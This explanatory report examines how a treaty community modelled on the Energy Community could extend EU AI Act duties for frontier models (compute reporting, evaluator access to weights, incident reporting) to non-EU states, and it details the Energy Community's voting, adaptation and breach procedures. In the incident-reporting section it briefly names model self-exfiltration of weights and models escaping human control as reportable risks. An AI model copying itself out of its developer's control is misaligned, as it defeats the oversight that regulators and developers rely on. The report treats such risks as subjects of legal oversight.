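# Treaty communities as a way to extend frontier AI safety obligations beyond a bloc

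## What a treaty community is and which frontier AI duties it might carry

The European Union's AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, places safety duties on the companies that develop the most capable AI models. Its authority ends at the EU's border, but a company may train a model in one country, keep it in a data centre in a second and sell access to it in a hundred others. If someone uses that model to attack a power grid, the government of the affected country may have no right to question the developer.

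The AI Act covers any provider (the company that develops a model and puts it on the market) that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based, as the marked-up text in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. But the EU's border limits whom the Act protects and where officials may go. A developer that offers a model in Serbia and nowhere in the EU has no obligations to the European Commission, the EU's executive, for that model. In July 2026 the EU gave Commission officials the power to inspect the premises of companies whose AI systems they supervise. The text on EUR-Lex, the EU's online register of law, confines this power to premises "located in the Union", so officials cannot use it to inspect a data centre just across the border.

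A treaty community is a treaty under which states outside a bloc take on a defined part of the bloc's law, with joint institutions to update and enforce it. Two have run long enough to have a track record: the Energy Community, which extends EU energy law to states such as Serbia and Ukraine, and the European Economic Area (EEA), through which Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein take part in the EU's internal market. No treaty community for AI exists. The EU's AI Act had not been added to the EEA Agreement by 12 November 2026, according to the Norwegian government note in Europalov's *KI-forordningen* (2026). Any account of how a treaty community would work for AI therefore combines inference from other fields with the duties already in EU law.

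### The four parts

"Treaty community" is a label of convenience rather than a category of EU law. A treaty earns it by having four parts.

A treaty community first needs a list of binding laws. An annex names particular acts, such as a directive on electricity markets, and each state commits to putting them into effect at home. EU lawyers call the whole body of EU law in force the acquis, and the annex contains part of it. Since the rules already exist, governments negotiate only which acts go on the list, by what date, and with what changes of wording.

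The treaty also needs a way to update its list of acts, usually a joint committee or council that can add new acts and drop repealed ones without a new treaty each time. Updates matter more for AI than in most fields. The EU amended the AI Act less than two years after it entered into force, and a neighbour that had copied the 2024 text would now have the wrong dates for high-risk systems and lack two prohibitions.

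The remaining parts concern breaches. A surveillance body, separate from the governments it watches, checks whether states have done what they promised and can start proceedings against them. Dispute settlement then determines whether a breach occurred and what follows from it. A court does this for the three EEA states outside the EU, and a council of ministers does it in the Energy Community.

EU membership has all four parts and more. A member state takes on the whole acquis, and in return it votes on new law in the Council, elects members of the European Parliament and nominates a commissioner. A state in a treaty community takes on only part of the acquis, but it has no vote in the EU's own institutions when they write the acts that are later added to its annex. This lack of a vote is the long-standing democratic objection to treaty communities.

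In an ordinary trade agreement, each side keeps its own law and makes promises about access to its market. Under the EU's agreement with Canada, officials may discuss bringing their regulations closer together, but neither side has to adopt the other's. A government with a grievance can ask for an arbitration panel, and no standing body looks for breaches.

Parties to a framework convention commit to even less. They agree on aims and leave the specifics to later protocols or national law, as in the 1992 United Nations climate convention. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with a wider membership than the EU, opened a framework convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Parties to the convention agree to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It contains no compute threshold, right of access to models or deadline for reporting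 incidents.

These categories overlap. The EU's association agreement with Ukraine, signed in 2014, is largely a trade agreement, but its annexes list EU acts that Ukraine must bring into its own law. It has no independent surveillance body.

### Reporting training compute

Most of the AI Act concerns AI systems in particular uses, such as hiring or policing. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. Its strictest rules apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", the legal category for the most capable ones. The risks that concern the European Commission include help with chemical or biological attacks, large-scale cyberattacks and models that escape human control. Three duties in this chapter are natural candidates for a treaty community: reporting training compute, evaluating models and giving regulators access to evaluate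 them, and reporting serious incidents. The amending act of July 2026, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 or the "Digital Omnibus on AI", did not change the 2024 text of Articles 51 to 55, which contain the duties, or of Articles 88 to 94 and 101, which contain the means of enforcement.

A model usually enters the category because of the amount of computation used to train it. Under Article 51, the law presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities", and therefore systemic risk, once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The European Commission's *Article 51* page, which gives the text as of 27 July 2026, still includes this figure. A floating-point operation is one step of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers that may have a fractional part. The total number of these steps is a rough measure of how much computing went into training. A good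 AI chip performs around 10^15 of them a second, so ten thousand such chips running at full speed would pass the threshold in about twelve days.

Compute is only a proxy for capability, so the Act allows classifications to be corrected in both directions. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it. It can do this on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises it. A provider whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, but the classification stands if the Commission finds the argument weak.

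Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting this threshold or learning that it will, and must include the information that demonstrates this (European Commission, *Article 52*). Because companies plan training runs of this size well ahead, the two weeks can begin before training has finished. If a provider doesn't give notice and the Commission finds out anyway, the Commission may designate the model on its own initiative. The Commission must also publish a list of the models in the category, leaving out trade secrets.

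Article 52 imposes a narrow form of compute reporting. The duty falls on the model's developer and arises when a model crosses a single threshold. Data centre operators don't have to report who is training what, and governments don't have to count the computing capacity on their territory. This matters for neighbouring states. According to the Norwegian note in Europalov, few or no Norwegian companies provide general-purpose models. If Norway copied Article 52 word for word, it might receive no notifications for a long time, however many data centres it hosted. A treaty meant to show where large training runs take place would have to go beyond current EU law.

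The threshold can also change. The European Commission has explained it as a way to capture models that match or exceed the most advanced so far, and the most advanced models keep getting larger. Article 51 therefore requires the Commission to adjust the figure when necessary by a delegated act, a form of secondary law that the Commission adopts by itself but that the European Parliament or the Council can block within three months, or six if either asks for longer. In May 2026 a Commission page described the threshold as "currently under review". A treaty annex that quoted 10^25 could be out of date within months of a change. An annex that referred to Article 51 "as amended from time to time" would stay current, but it would let the Commission rewrite a foreign state's law without asking that state. Every treaty community has to settle somewhere between these two approaches, and the choice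 is starker for frontier AI than in most fields.

### Evaluating models and opening them to regulators

The duty to evaluate falls first on the provider. Article 55 requires it to test its model with standardised methods that reflect the state of the art, and to conduct and document adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model do harm. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against intrusion. Under Article 53, as given in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, companies that publish their models under a free and open-source licence are exempt from some of the Act's paperwork, unless the models pose systemic risk. A provider based outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it, and until the EEA adopts the Act, this applies to a company in Oslo as well as one in San Francisco.

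Companies that assess their own compliance have an obvious incentive to be lenient, so the Commission has increasingly intrusive powers to investigate for itself. It can request the technical documentation that providers must keep, and any further information it needs to judge compliance (Springlex, *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information*, 2024). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls this power the foundation of the whole enforcement structure, because officials cannot tell whether a company has met its obligations without knowing what its model can do or how the company trained it. That seems right, although the Commission would still be relying largely on documents the company wrote.

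Article 92 goes further: the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, may evaluate a model itself when the information it has gathered is not enough to assess compliance, or when it is investigating systemic risk at Union level. It must first consult the board of member state representatives. The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the testing, and it may demand access to the model through an API (the interface through which other software sends a model requests) or other technical means, including source code. The demand must state its legal basis, its reasons, a time limit and the fine for refusal, according to the European Commission's *Article 92* page.

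*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (European Commission, 2026) made clear only in July 2026 how deep that access can go. Access may extend to the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, and to the infrastructure that hosts it. Evaluators may inspect and change the system's state while interacting with it, and they may receive every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The Commission can also order the provider to switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do, so far as the integrity and confidentiality of the test require it. This precaution is sensible because a provider that could watch one test could use what it learned to prepare for the next.

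The same regulation requires the Commission to examine the experts' ownership, funding and staff ties to AI companies, and their contracts with providers over at least the previous twelve months. Experts must keep what they see confidential and maintain security protocols throughout their appointment. A provider may object to an expert who does not meet the criteria.

This duty is the hardest of the three to share with a non-member, because anyone who copies a model's weights has the model. A provider that must give the Commission access to its weights can rely on EU professional secrecy rules and the EU's courts. If a treaty community gave similar access to a surveillance body outside the EU, that body would need equally strong secrecy rules, technical security and judicial review, or providers would have a fair reason to resist.

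### Reporting serious incidents

Article 55 also requires providers of models with systemic risk to track serious incidents and report them, along with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office and, "as appropriate", to national authorities. In draft guidance, the European Commission (2025) quotes the Act's four kinds of serious incident: death or serious harm to a person's health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; infringement of EU law that protects fundamental rights; and serious harm to property or the environment.

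The article's only timing requirement is "without undue delay". Specific deadlines are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter sets a deadline for the first report that depends on the type of harm and runs from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved.

| What the model's involvement led to | First report due within |
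|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft or self-exfiltration of model weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to start the reporting period. The company must update its report at least every four weeks while the incident is unresolved and file a final report no later than 60 days after resolution. Infrastructure disruption ranks as more urgent than death, presumably because a failing grid can still get worse. The Code adds the second row, which has no counterpart among the Act's four kinds of incident. It covers "self-exfiltration", in which a model copies its own weights out of the company's control.

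The Code is voluntary. Companies can follow it to demonstrate compliance with Article 55, but those that don't must persuade the Commission that their own methods are adequate. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign. The Digital Omnibus made the Code's limited legal status clearer by removing the Commission's power to approve such codes through an implementing act. According to Recital 41, as given in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and create no presumption that a company complies with the law.

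Treaty communities work by listing binding acts. A list that named the AI Act would extend the "without undue delay" requirement to neighbouring states, but not the deadlines of two, five, ten and fifteen days, unless the treaty made them obligations of its own. If it did, the neighbouring states would have a firmer rule than the EU's members, despite being the junior partners.

The Act's wording also creates a problem. Providers have to assess systemic risks "at Union level", and one of the four kinds of incident is an infringement of Union law. Read literally, those phrases leave out harm that stays in Serbia or Iceland, so these countries would be enforcing a law that protects only others. An adaptation stating that references to the Union include the other parties would easily fix this.

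### Who enforces the duties

National authorities enforce the AI Act for most AI systems, and they started slowly. By March 2026, the Commission's list of national contact points had entries for eight of the 27 member states, according to *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), written for the European Parliament's research service. For general-purpose models, Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive enforcement power, which it exercises through the AI Office, so national authorities cannot fine a developer for breaching Article 55.

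The Digital Omnibus went further in the same direction by giving the AI Office sole charge of many AI systems that a company builds on its own model, such as a chatbot. The power to inspect premises is part of this newer authority over systems. For the models themselves, the Commission relies on documents, access and Article 93, which lets it require a provider to comply, to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Omnibus also promised the AI Office "adequate resources", subject to the EU's annual budget.

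The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. The European Commission gives that date for the Act as a whole, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92* gives it for the power to evaluate models. Since then the Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The grounds in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* include breaking the rules intentionally or negligently, supplying misleading information and refusing access to a model. The €15 million ceiling applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million, and for a company with a turnover of €100 billion the ceiling is €3 billion.

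Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. It has five years from the breach to act, and investigative steps restart that period, up to a limit of ten years, not counting time spent in court. Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 allows the Commission to order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings if the case is urgent, there is a risk of serious damage to health or safety, and a breach appears likely on first examination.

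This concentration of power in Brussels simplifies matters inside the EU but makes the frontier duties harder to extend to a treaty community. When national authorities enforce a rule, a non-member can appoint its own authority to do the same work. No national authority enforces the frontier duties, so a neighbouring state would have to either let the Commission's decisions bind companies on its territory or join other states in giving a separate body the same powers to demand model weights, order interim measures and levy fines. Norway already faces a version of this choice. Its government considers the implementing regulation relevant to the EEA and acceptable. As part of bringing the AI Act into the EEA Agreement, it is still assessing what adaptations the regulation would need.

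## The Energy Community and how it binds states outside the EU

The Energy Community extends EU law on electricity, gas and related fields to nine of the EU's neighbours. It grew out of the Athens Process, a series of talks on a regional energy market in south-east Europe that led to memoranda of understanding in 2002 and 2003. In June 2003 EU leaders meeting in Thessaloniki encouraged governments in the region to conclude a legally binding agreement. Those governments signed a treaty with the European Community, the EU's legal predecessor, on 25 October 2005, and it entered into force on 1 July 2006.

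The treaty text from the Energy Community (2023) lists the original non-EU signatories as Albania, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Bulgaria, Croatia, Macedonia, Montenegro, Romania, Serbia and the United Nations mission that then administered Kosovo. Bulgaria, Romania and Croatia later joined the EU and, under Article 99, became "Participants", EU members that may take part in discussions but have no vote of their own. Moldova, Ukraine and Georgia have also joined the treaty, so its parties are again the EU and nine non-EU members, called Contracting Parties.

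To join, a state needs the unanimous agreement of the Ministerial Council, made up of the parties' energy ministers, and a protocol that sets a deadline for applying each EU act. The Council approved Moldova and Ukraine in December 2009. Moldova signed its protocol in March 2010, eleven weeks after the protocol's deadline for applying the main electricity and gas directives. Ukraine signed that September and had until January 2012 to apply them. Georgia, an observer since 2007, signed in October 2016 on gentler terms, which suggest that the parties were willing to concede a good deal to bring a state in. Georgia's networks had no direct connection to those of any other party, so the rules on cross-border exchange with them apply only once a physical link exists. The protocol also exempted two pipelines, one carrying Azerbaijani gas and one carrying Russian gas to Armenia, from the main gas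 rules until 31 August 2026.

The Ministerial Council meets at least once a year and takes the most important decisions. Senior officials in the Permanent High Level Group prepare its work, and a Regulatory Board in Athens brings together the national energy regulators. A Secretariat in Vienna reports every year on how well the parties carry out their obligations. The budget for all this is small. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision on the position to be adopted* (2021) gives a planned figure of about €5.1 million for 2023, with the EU paying 94.78% of it. A Contracting Party might fairly question the Secretariat's independence when the EU pays nearly all the costs. The treaty addresses this by barring Secretariat staff from taking instructions from any party and by giving the Secretariat no power to make law.

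### A list of EU laws, with local changes

The central obligations are in Title II of the treaty, which covers "the extension of the acquis communautaire". Title II applies only in the territory of the Contracting Parties, since EU members already have these laws. Article 10 requires each Contracting Party to implement the energy acts in Annex I on the treaty's timetable. In February 2026 the annex had fourteen entries, including the EU's directives on the electricity market, renewable energy and energy efficiency. Article 16 adds environmental laws, such as emission limits for large power plants, and Article 20 also lists the renewables directive, which is already in Annex I. Articles 18 and 19 instead contain the main competition prohibitions themselves, against cartels, abuse of a dominant position and state aid that distorts competition, and refer to the EU's own rules for the criteria.

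Four of the fourteen entries in Annex I are delegated or implementing regulations, which the Commission adopts by itself. The Ministerial Council added each one by decision. If a treaty handled the AI Act the same way, a new compute threshold would apply in the neighbouring states only after their ministers had voted on it.

When the Energy Community's Ministerial Council decides to add an act to the list, the decision binds the states to which it is addressed, and Article 89 requires them to implement it in their own legal systems within a set period. An EU regulation applies directly to companies inside the EU from the day it takes effect, but it doesn't bind a Serbian power company until Serbia passes a law or its regulator issues a rule. Every act therefore has to go through nine national procedures, which cause most of the delay.

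Article 24 requires the Energy Community to adapt each act to its own institutions and to "the specific situation of each of the Contracting Parties" before adding it to the list. Many of the changes concern dates, but some are substantive. In November 2021, ministers adopted the planning duties in the EU's 2030 energy and climate laws but left out the numerical targets, because the modelling behind them was unfinished. The Commission proposed figures for each state a year later. The EU's emissions trading directive is also in Annex I, but only in part. Under the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision on the position to be taken* (2022), the Energy Community would adopt only the provisions that its emissions monitoring rules depend on, without a carbon price. Readers therefore need the decisions behind the annex, as well as the annex itself, to see what these states have agreed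 to.

The Ministerial Council can also adapt obligations for a single state in trouble. In December 2025, at Ukraine's request, it allowed the country to keep running large combustion plants covered by its national emissions plan until martial law ends or until the end of 2028, whichever comes first. Ukraine's Ministry of Energy announced the decision in *Mykola Kolisnyk on the Results of the Energy Community Ministerial Council Meeting* (2025).

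Under Article 25, the Energy Community "may" take measures to implement amendments to the listed laws, in line with the evolution of EU law. Because these updates are optional, the list can fall behind EU law without anyone breaching the treaty, and it has. According to the European Commission, the Contracting Parties were still using the EU's 2009 electricity directive in November 2021, although the EU had replaced it in 2019. They were also still using a 2004 directive on security of gas supply, although the EU had replaced its rules in 2010 and again in 2017.

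The parties can incorporate EU law much faster in an emergency. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the EU adopted a regulation on filling gas storage on 29 June 2022, and the Ministerial Council incorporated it three months later, on 30 September. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision on the position to be taken* (2024) records that the Contracting Parties had to have the necessary laws in force by 1 October, the next day. Bosnia and Herzegovina, North Macedonia and Serbia missed that deadline, and the ministers could not make the parliaments act faster.

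### Who proposes and who votes

The treaty has three voting rules for new measures, depending on how much of Europe a measure would cover.

| Purpose of the measure | Where it applies | Who may propose it | What it needs to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending EU law (Title II) | The Contracting Parties | The European Commission | A majority of votes cast, with only the Contracting Parties voting |
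| Running cross-border energy networks (Title III) | The Contracting Parties and eight EU member states | Any party or the Secretariat | Two-thirds of votes cast, including the EU's |
| Creating a single energy market (Title IV) | The Contracting Parties and the whole EU | Any party | Unanimity |

Under Article 79, only the Commission can propose measures that extend EU law, and it may change or withdraw its proposal at any time before the vote. Article 80 gives each Contracting Party one vote, and the EU doesn't vote. Article 81 requires a simple majority of the votes cast, so if all nine states vote, five can bind the other four. Fewer may be enough, because the Council can act when two-thirds of the ten parties attend, and abstentions don't count as votes. If the EU and six Contracting Parties attend and one of the six abstains, three votes are enough.

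A majority can impose an EU law on a state that voted against it, but that state cannot propose a different text. It can only try to persuade its neighbours to vote no or the Commission to redraft. Redrafting does happen. Under the Energy Community's *Conclusions 78th Permanent High Level Group Meeting*, from December 2025, the Commission was to circulate amendments to a draft decision to address the concerns of individual Contracting Parties, which had until 12 January to respond. These states therefore have real influence, though it depends on the Commission's willingness to listen.

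The rules for cross-border networks and the single market are more balanced, since any party can make a proposal. They also bind at least part of the EU, so the EU has protected itself by requiring its own yes vote for network measures and keeping a veto over single-market measures. No measure can pass under any of the three rules if the EU opposes it.

The power to outvote a state has been weaker in practice than on paper. Decisions are "generally taken by consensus", according to the Energy Community's *Ministerial Council* page. In 2020 the Commission proposed updating the rules on energy statistics, probably one of the less contentious subjects in EU law, and Serbia vetoed the decision. In 2021 the Commission proposed a new version that took account of Serbia's objections.

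Serbia could do that because the Commission was treating such updates as amendments to the treaty, which need unanimity under Article 100. It took the same view of the first electricity decision and the climate laws in 2021. By December 2022 it had changed its approach and classed several updates, including one that added acts to Annex I, as needing only a simple majority. A year later the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision on the position to be taken* (2023) described another change to Annex I as one for the Contracting Parties alone to vote on, under Article 80. The treaty doesn't settle which legal basis applies, so whether a single state can block an update has depended on which one is chosen. Article 25 allows a majority to keep listed laws up to date, while Article 100 requires unanimity to amend Titles I to VII or to take on "other parts" of EU energy law. A new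 directive that replaces an old one and adds to it could fall under either.

### Interpretation by the EU's courts

Because two countries can adopt the same words and apply them differently, Article 94 requires the Energy Community's institutions to follow the case law of the EU's courts when interpreting any term or concept that comes from EU law. It sets no cut-off date, so a future judgment counts as much as one from before 2005. If the courts have not yet ruled on a point, the Ministerial Council gives guidance, which does not prejudge a later ruling by the courts.

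For the EU, this prevents the common rules from splitting into two versions. The Contracting Parties lose further control, since a lawsuit between, say, a German company and a Dutch regulator can change the meaning of their obligations. The treaty gives their courts no procedure for referring questions to the Court of Justice, which courts in EU member states can do. Article 94 is also addressed to the Energy Community's institutions, and it does not specify how closely a judge in Albania or Moldova must follow the Court's rulings.

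### The electricity package, from Brussels to national law

The largest recent addition to the treaty is the Electricity Integration Package, a set of nine EU acts meant to let the Contracting Parties join the EU's power market before they join the EU. The main step is market coupling, in which a shared algorithm matches bids to buy and sell electricity across several countries and simultaneously allocates capacity on the lines between them. Power then tends to flow from where it is cheap to where it is expensive, and traders do not have to book line capacity separately.

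The EU adopted four of the nine acts on 5 June 2019. They are the electricity directive, the regulation on the electricity market, a regulation on preparing for supply crises, and the regulation that governs ACER, the EU's agency for cooperation between energy regulators. The other five are technical codes for trading and grid operation, dating from 2015 to 2017.

The Ministerial Council incorporated the directive and the crisis regulation on 30 November 2021, almost two and a half years after the EU adopted them. The AI Act was in place for less time than that before the EU amended it.

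The remaining seven acts were harder to extend because a measure that extends EU law binds only the Contracting Parties, while cross-border power lines involve operators on both sides. Such a measure could require Serbia's grid operator to offer capacity to Hungary under the EU's trading rules, but could not require Hungary's operator to do the same for Serbia. The obvious remedy was to amend the treaty. While amendments were pending, the European Commission worked out what it called "alternative solutions" under the existing text. It put the second electricity decision to a two-thirds vote that included the EU, and added a "Procedural Act" that would bind both the EU and the Contracting Parties. The Commission explained that the act would allow ACER and ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, to take on tasks in cross-border matters between the two groups. Both texts passed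 on 15 December 2022.

This fix was clever but somewhat of a stretch, because Article 86 describes Procedural Acts as a tool for organisational, budgetary and transparency issues, and linking two electricity markets goes beyond those. Incident reporting for AI could run into the same difficulty, because a treaty that only extended EU duties outwards would oblige a neighbouring state to send reports to the EU without obliging the EU to send any back.

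The two electricity decisions gave the Contracting Parties until 31 December 2023 to put the whole package into national law, and all nine missed the deadline. The Secretariat wrote to them in January 2024, the first step towards breach proceedings. Three governments replied that they were still drafting, and six did not reply, according to the European Commission.

By December 2025, two years after the deadline, only Serbia and Moldova had written the full package into national law (Energy Community, 2025). Serbia then became the first Contracting Party to enter the phase in which the Commission verifies compliance (Balkan Green Energy News, *Serbia is first Energy Community contracting party to enter verification phase*, 2025). Ukraine's parliament passed its law on 7 April 2026, according to slides from the Energy Community's Secretariat.

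No Contracting Party has yet coupled its market with the EU's under the package. The Secretariat expects the first coupling in 2028 at the earliest, nine years after the EU adopted the main acts. Delay has become more expensive since 1 January 2026, when the EU began applying its carbon border charge, a levy on imports of carbon-intensive goods, to electricity from the Contracting Parties. Market coupling is a condition for exemption. Ministers meeting in July 2026 "generally welcomed" a Commission proposal to amend the charge, according to the Energy Community (2026).

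| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 5 June 2019 | The EU adopts the four main acts |
| 30 November 2021 | The Ministerial Council incorporates two of them |
| 15 December 2022 | The Ministerial Council incorporates the other two and the five technical codes |
| 31 December 2023 | Deadline for national laws, which all nine states miss |
| December 2025 | Serbia and Moldova have complete national laws |
| 2028 | Earliest date for market coupling |

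Most of the delay was political or administrative. The decisions gave the Contracting Parties two years for the first part and one for the second. Members of a treaty community do not have to write the law themselves, but they still have to pass it, staff a regulator to apply it and convince the Commission that the result is good enough.

### Implementation scores

Each year the Secretariat scores the Contracting Parties on how far they have written the listed laws into national law and put them into practice. It draws on reviews of legislation, dispute cases, country missions, market analysis and interviews, according to the Energy Community's *About the applied methodology*.

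Moldova came first for the second year running in the Energy Community's *2025 Report*, with 74% overall. Moldova's Ministry of Energy, in *For the Second Year in a Row, Moldova Tops the Energy Community* (2025), also gives the country's scores by subject, including 69% for markets and integration, 77% for decarbonisation and 78% for energy security. According to the report's summary, the lowest overall score was about 26%, and the gap between the strongest and weakest performers widened to 48 percentage points. The trade site Serbia Energy describes how most other members' scores changed.

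| Contracting Party | Result in the 2025 report | Electricity package in national law |
|---|---|---|
| Moldova | 74%, the highest score | Complete by December 2025 |
| Serbia | Among the three strongest reformers | Complete by December 2025 |
| North Macedonia | Among the three strongest reformers | Incomplete in December 2025 |
| Montenegro | Progress through a new energy law | Incomplete in December 2025 |
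| Albania | Largely stable | Incomplete in December 2025 |
| Georgia | Largely stable | Incomplete in December 2025 |
| Ukraine | Slight decline in governance | Incomplete in December 2025; law passed in April 2026 |
| Bosnia and Herzegovina | Decline | Incomplete in December 2025 |
| Kosovo | Decline | Incomplete in December 2025 |

These figures need careful reading because the body that promotes the treaty also does the scoring, and turning the state of a gas market into a percentage takes a good deal of judgement. The list of laws also keeps growing, so a state can do more each year and still see its score fall. Artur Lorkowski, the Secretariat's director, made that point about a slight overall decline in the 2024 report. Even so, a 48-point gap is too wide to come from the scoring method alone. All nine states have the same kind of obligation under the treaty, but some have met most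 of it and at least one has met perhaps a quarter.

### How the scope has grown, and how a state can leave

The 2005 treaty covered electricity and gas. In December 2008 the Ministerial Council extended it to oil, though the articles on technical standards, external trade and mutual help in a supply crisis don't apply to oil. In 2012 the Council adopted the EU's directive on emergency oil stocks, with a compliance deadline of 1 January 2023. A year after that deadline, five of the nine Contracting Parties had still not passed the necessary laws.

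The Energy Community extended its treaty to hydrogen and carbon dioxide in December 2023. The EU's 2022 regulation on cross-border energy infrastructure covered pipelines for both, and the Energy Community could not adopt it until the treaty covered them too. Ministers made the change in two steps at the same meeting. All ten parties first had to agree, under Article 100, to widen the treaty's definition of "Network Energy". The Contracting Parties could then add the regulation to Annex I by majority. It is sensible to require unanimity for entering a new field and a lighter procedure for adding laws within it.

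Article 100 allows the parties to extend the treaty to other energy products and to "other essential network infrastructures". This scope is broad, but it could not plausibly include duties on AI models, which would need a separate treaty.

The treaty is also formally temporary. Article 97 gave it a life of ten years, which the Ministerial Council can extend by unanimous vote. The Council extended it to 2026 in a 2013 vote, and to 2036 in a December 2023 vote. The European Commission argued for the second extension partly on the ground that existing commitments would take until well after 2026 to implement. If a vote to extend is not unanimous, the treaty can continue among only the parties that voted in favour, provided they make up at least two-thirds of the total.

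A party that wants to leave sooner can withdraw under Article 98 by giving the Secretariat six months' notice. The treaty doesn't require it to give a reason or pay a penalty. Six months is very short in an industry where a power station runs for forty years, and an investor who relied on the treaty alone would have little protection against a change of government. No party has used the clause so far. Bulgaria, Romania and Croatia ceased to be Contracting Parties by joining the EU, and the other six original members remain.

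## How the Energy Community deals with breaches

When a Contracting Party misses a deadline or ignores a listed law, ministers from the other parties decide whether it has broken the treaty. If the breach is serious and persistent, they can suspend some of the state's rights in the organisation. The treaty's provisions on breaches, Articles 90 to 93, include no court and no fines (Energy Community, 2026). Inside the EU, the Commission can take a government to the Court of Justice, which can order it to pay a daily penalty until it complies.

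Only states can face these proceedings. If a power company breaks a rule, its national regulator has to deal with the breach, and if the regulator does nothing, the case is against the country. The same procedure in an AI treaty could be used to establish that a state had no law on incident reporting, but not to act against a developer that hid an incident.

### From complaint to decision

Any party, the Secretariat or the Regulatory Board can bring a suspected breach to the Ministerial Council. Companies and campaign groups can't do so themselves, but they can complain to the Secretariat, which can also start a case on its own initiative. The treaty says little about what happens before ministers vote. Rules of procedure fill the gap, and the Energy Community's guide to them describes these steps:

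1. The Secretariat registers a case and gives it a number.
2. It sends the government an opening letter describing the suspected breach. The government has two months to comply or to defend itself.
3. If the reply doesn't settle the matter, the Secretariat sends a reasoned opinion, and the government has another two months to put things right.
4. The Secretariat submits a reasoned request, which asks the Ministerial Council to declare a breach.
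5. The Advisory Committee, a panel of independent lawyers, holds a public hearing and gives its opinion.
6. The Permanent High Level Group hears both sides and the Committee's president, and can then put the case on the agenda for the ministers' next meeting.

The Secretariat can skip the opening letter and the reasoned opinion when a state has simply not passed a law. It did this when Bosnia and Herzegovina failed to adopt the EU's rules on gas supply emergencies, according to the Energy Community's case summary. Revised rules also let complainants go to the Permanent High Level Group if the Secretariat drops their complaint. The group can order interim measures in urgent matters.

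The Advisory Committee is the closest thing to a court in this system. It has had five members since 2016, and each must have the qualifications for the highest judicial offices. According to the Energy Community's page on the Committee, ministers appoint them on the Secretariat's proposal, so the body that brings most of the arguments against a state also proposes the people who assess them. Ministers must ask for the Committee's opinion but don't have to follow it. Its opinions still have influence. Under the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision on the position to be taken* (2025), the EU was to approve a set of draft breach decisions in December 2025 if the Committee's opinions supported them.

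The majority that ministers need to find a breach under Article 91 depends on the part of the treaty at issue. They need a simple majority for Title II, which contains the duty to apply EU law, two-thirds for the rules on cross-border networks, and unanimity for the single-market rules. The accused state's vote doesn't count. The EU can vote on whether a state has broken EU law, although it has no vote when the Contracting Parties take on that law. The decision is binding and usually sets a date for compliance, but ministers cannot carry it out themselves.

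If the state still doesn't comply, Article 92 provides the only sanction. Any party, the Secretariat or the Regulatory Board can ask ministers to find a "serious and persistent breach", and the request must propose specific measures. Ministers may then suspend some of the state's rights under the treaty, including its right to vote and to attend meetings. They must agree unanimously, again excluding the accused state, so a single friendly government can protect it. They can later lift the measures by simple majority.

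### Eighteen years of cases

In early June 2026, the Energy Community's case register listed 213 cases since 2008, plus ten follow-up cases under Article 92. The Secretariat had dropped 80 of the 213 before sending an opening letter, and another 18 had only been registered. The remaining 115 count as opened. The Secretariat closed 43 of these before ministers decided them, ministers declared a breach in 47, and 25 were pending.

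| Contracting Party | Ended before a decision | Breach decision | Pending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bosnia and Herzegovina | 3 | 12 | 4 |
| Serbia | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| Ukraine | 6 | 7 | 0 |
| Kosovo | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Albania | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| North Macedonia | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Moldova | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Montenegro | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| Georgia | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 43 | 47 | 25 |

All 115 opened cases are against Contracting Parties. The register also lists three cases against the EU and one against Romania, but the Secretariat dropped all four before sending an opening letter. This isn't necessarily bias, since the treaty's main obligations apply only to the Contracting Parties, but it shows how one-sided enforcement becomes when obligations bind only one side.

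States differ widely in how often they settle cases before a decision. Moldova settled eight of its eleven finished cases this way, while Bosnia settled three of fifteen. Electricity cases are also more likely to end early than environmental ones. In electricity, 18 cases ended early and 13 led to a breach decision, but in environmental cases the figures are 5 and 15. Cost is probably one reason, since a government can often settle an electricity case by passing a law or telling its regulator to act, whereas cutting emissions from an old power station takes money.

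Breaches often continue after ministers declare them. The Energy Community's late-2022 list of Advisory Committee cases contains 29 in which ministers had declared a breach, and in 24 of these the breach continued. The Secretariat marked three others as rectified after the decision, all renewable-energy cases from 2015, and the remaining two as rectified only after an Article 92 case had begun.

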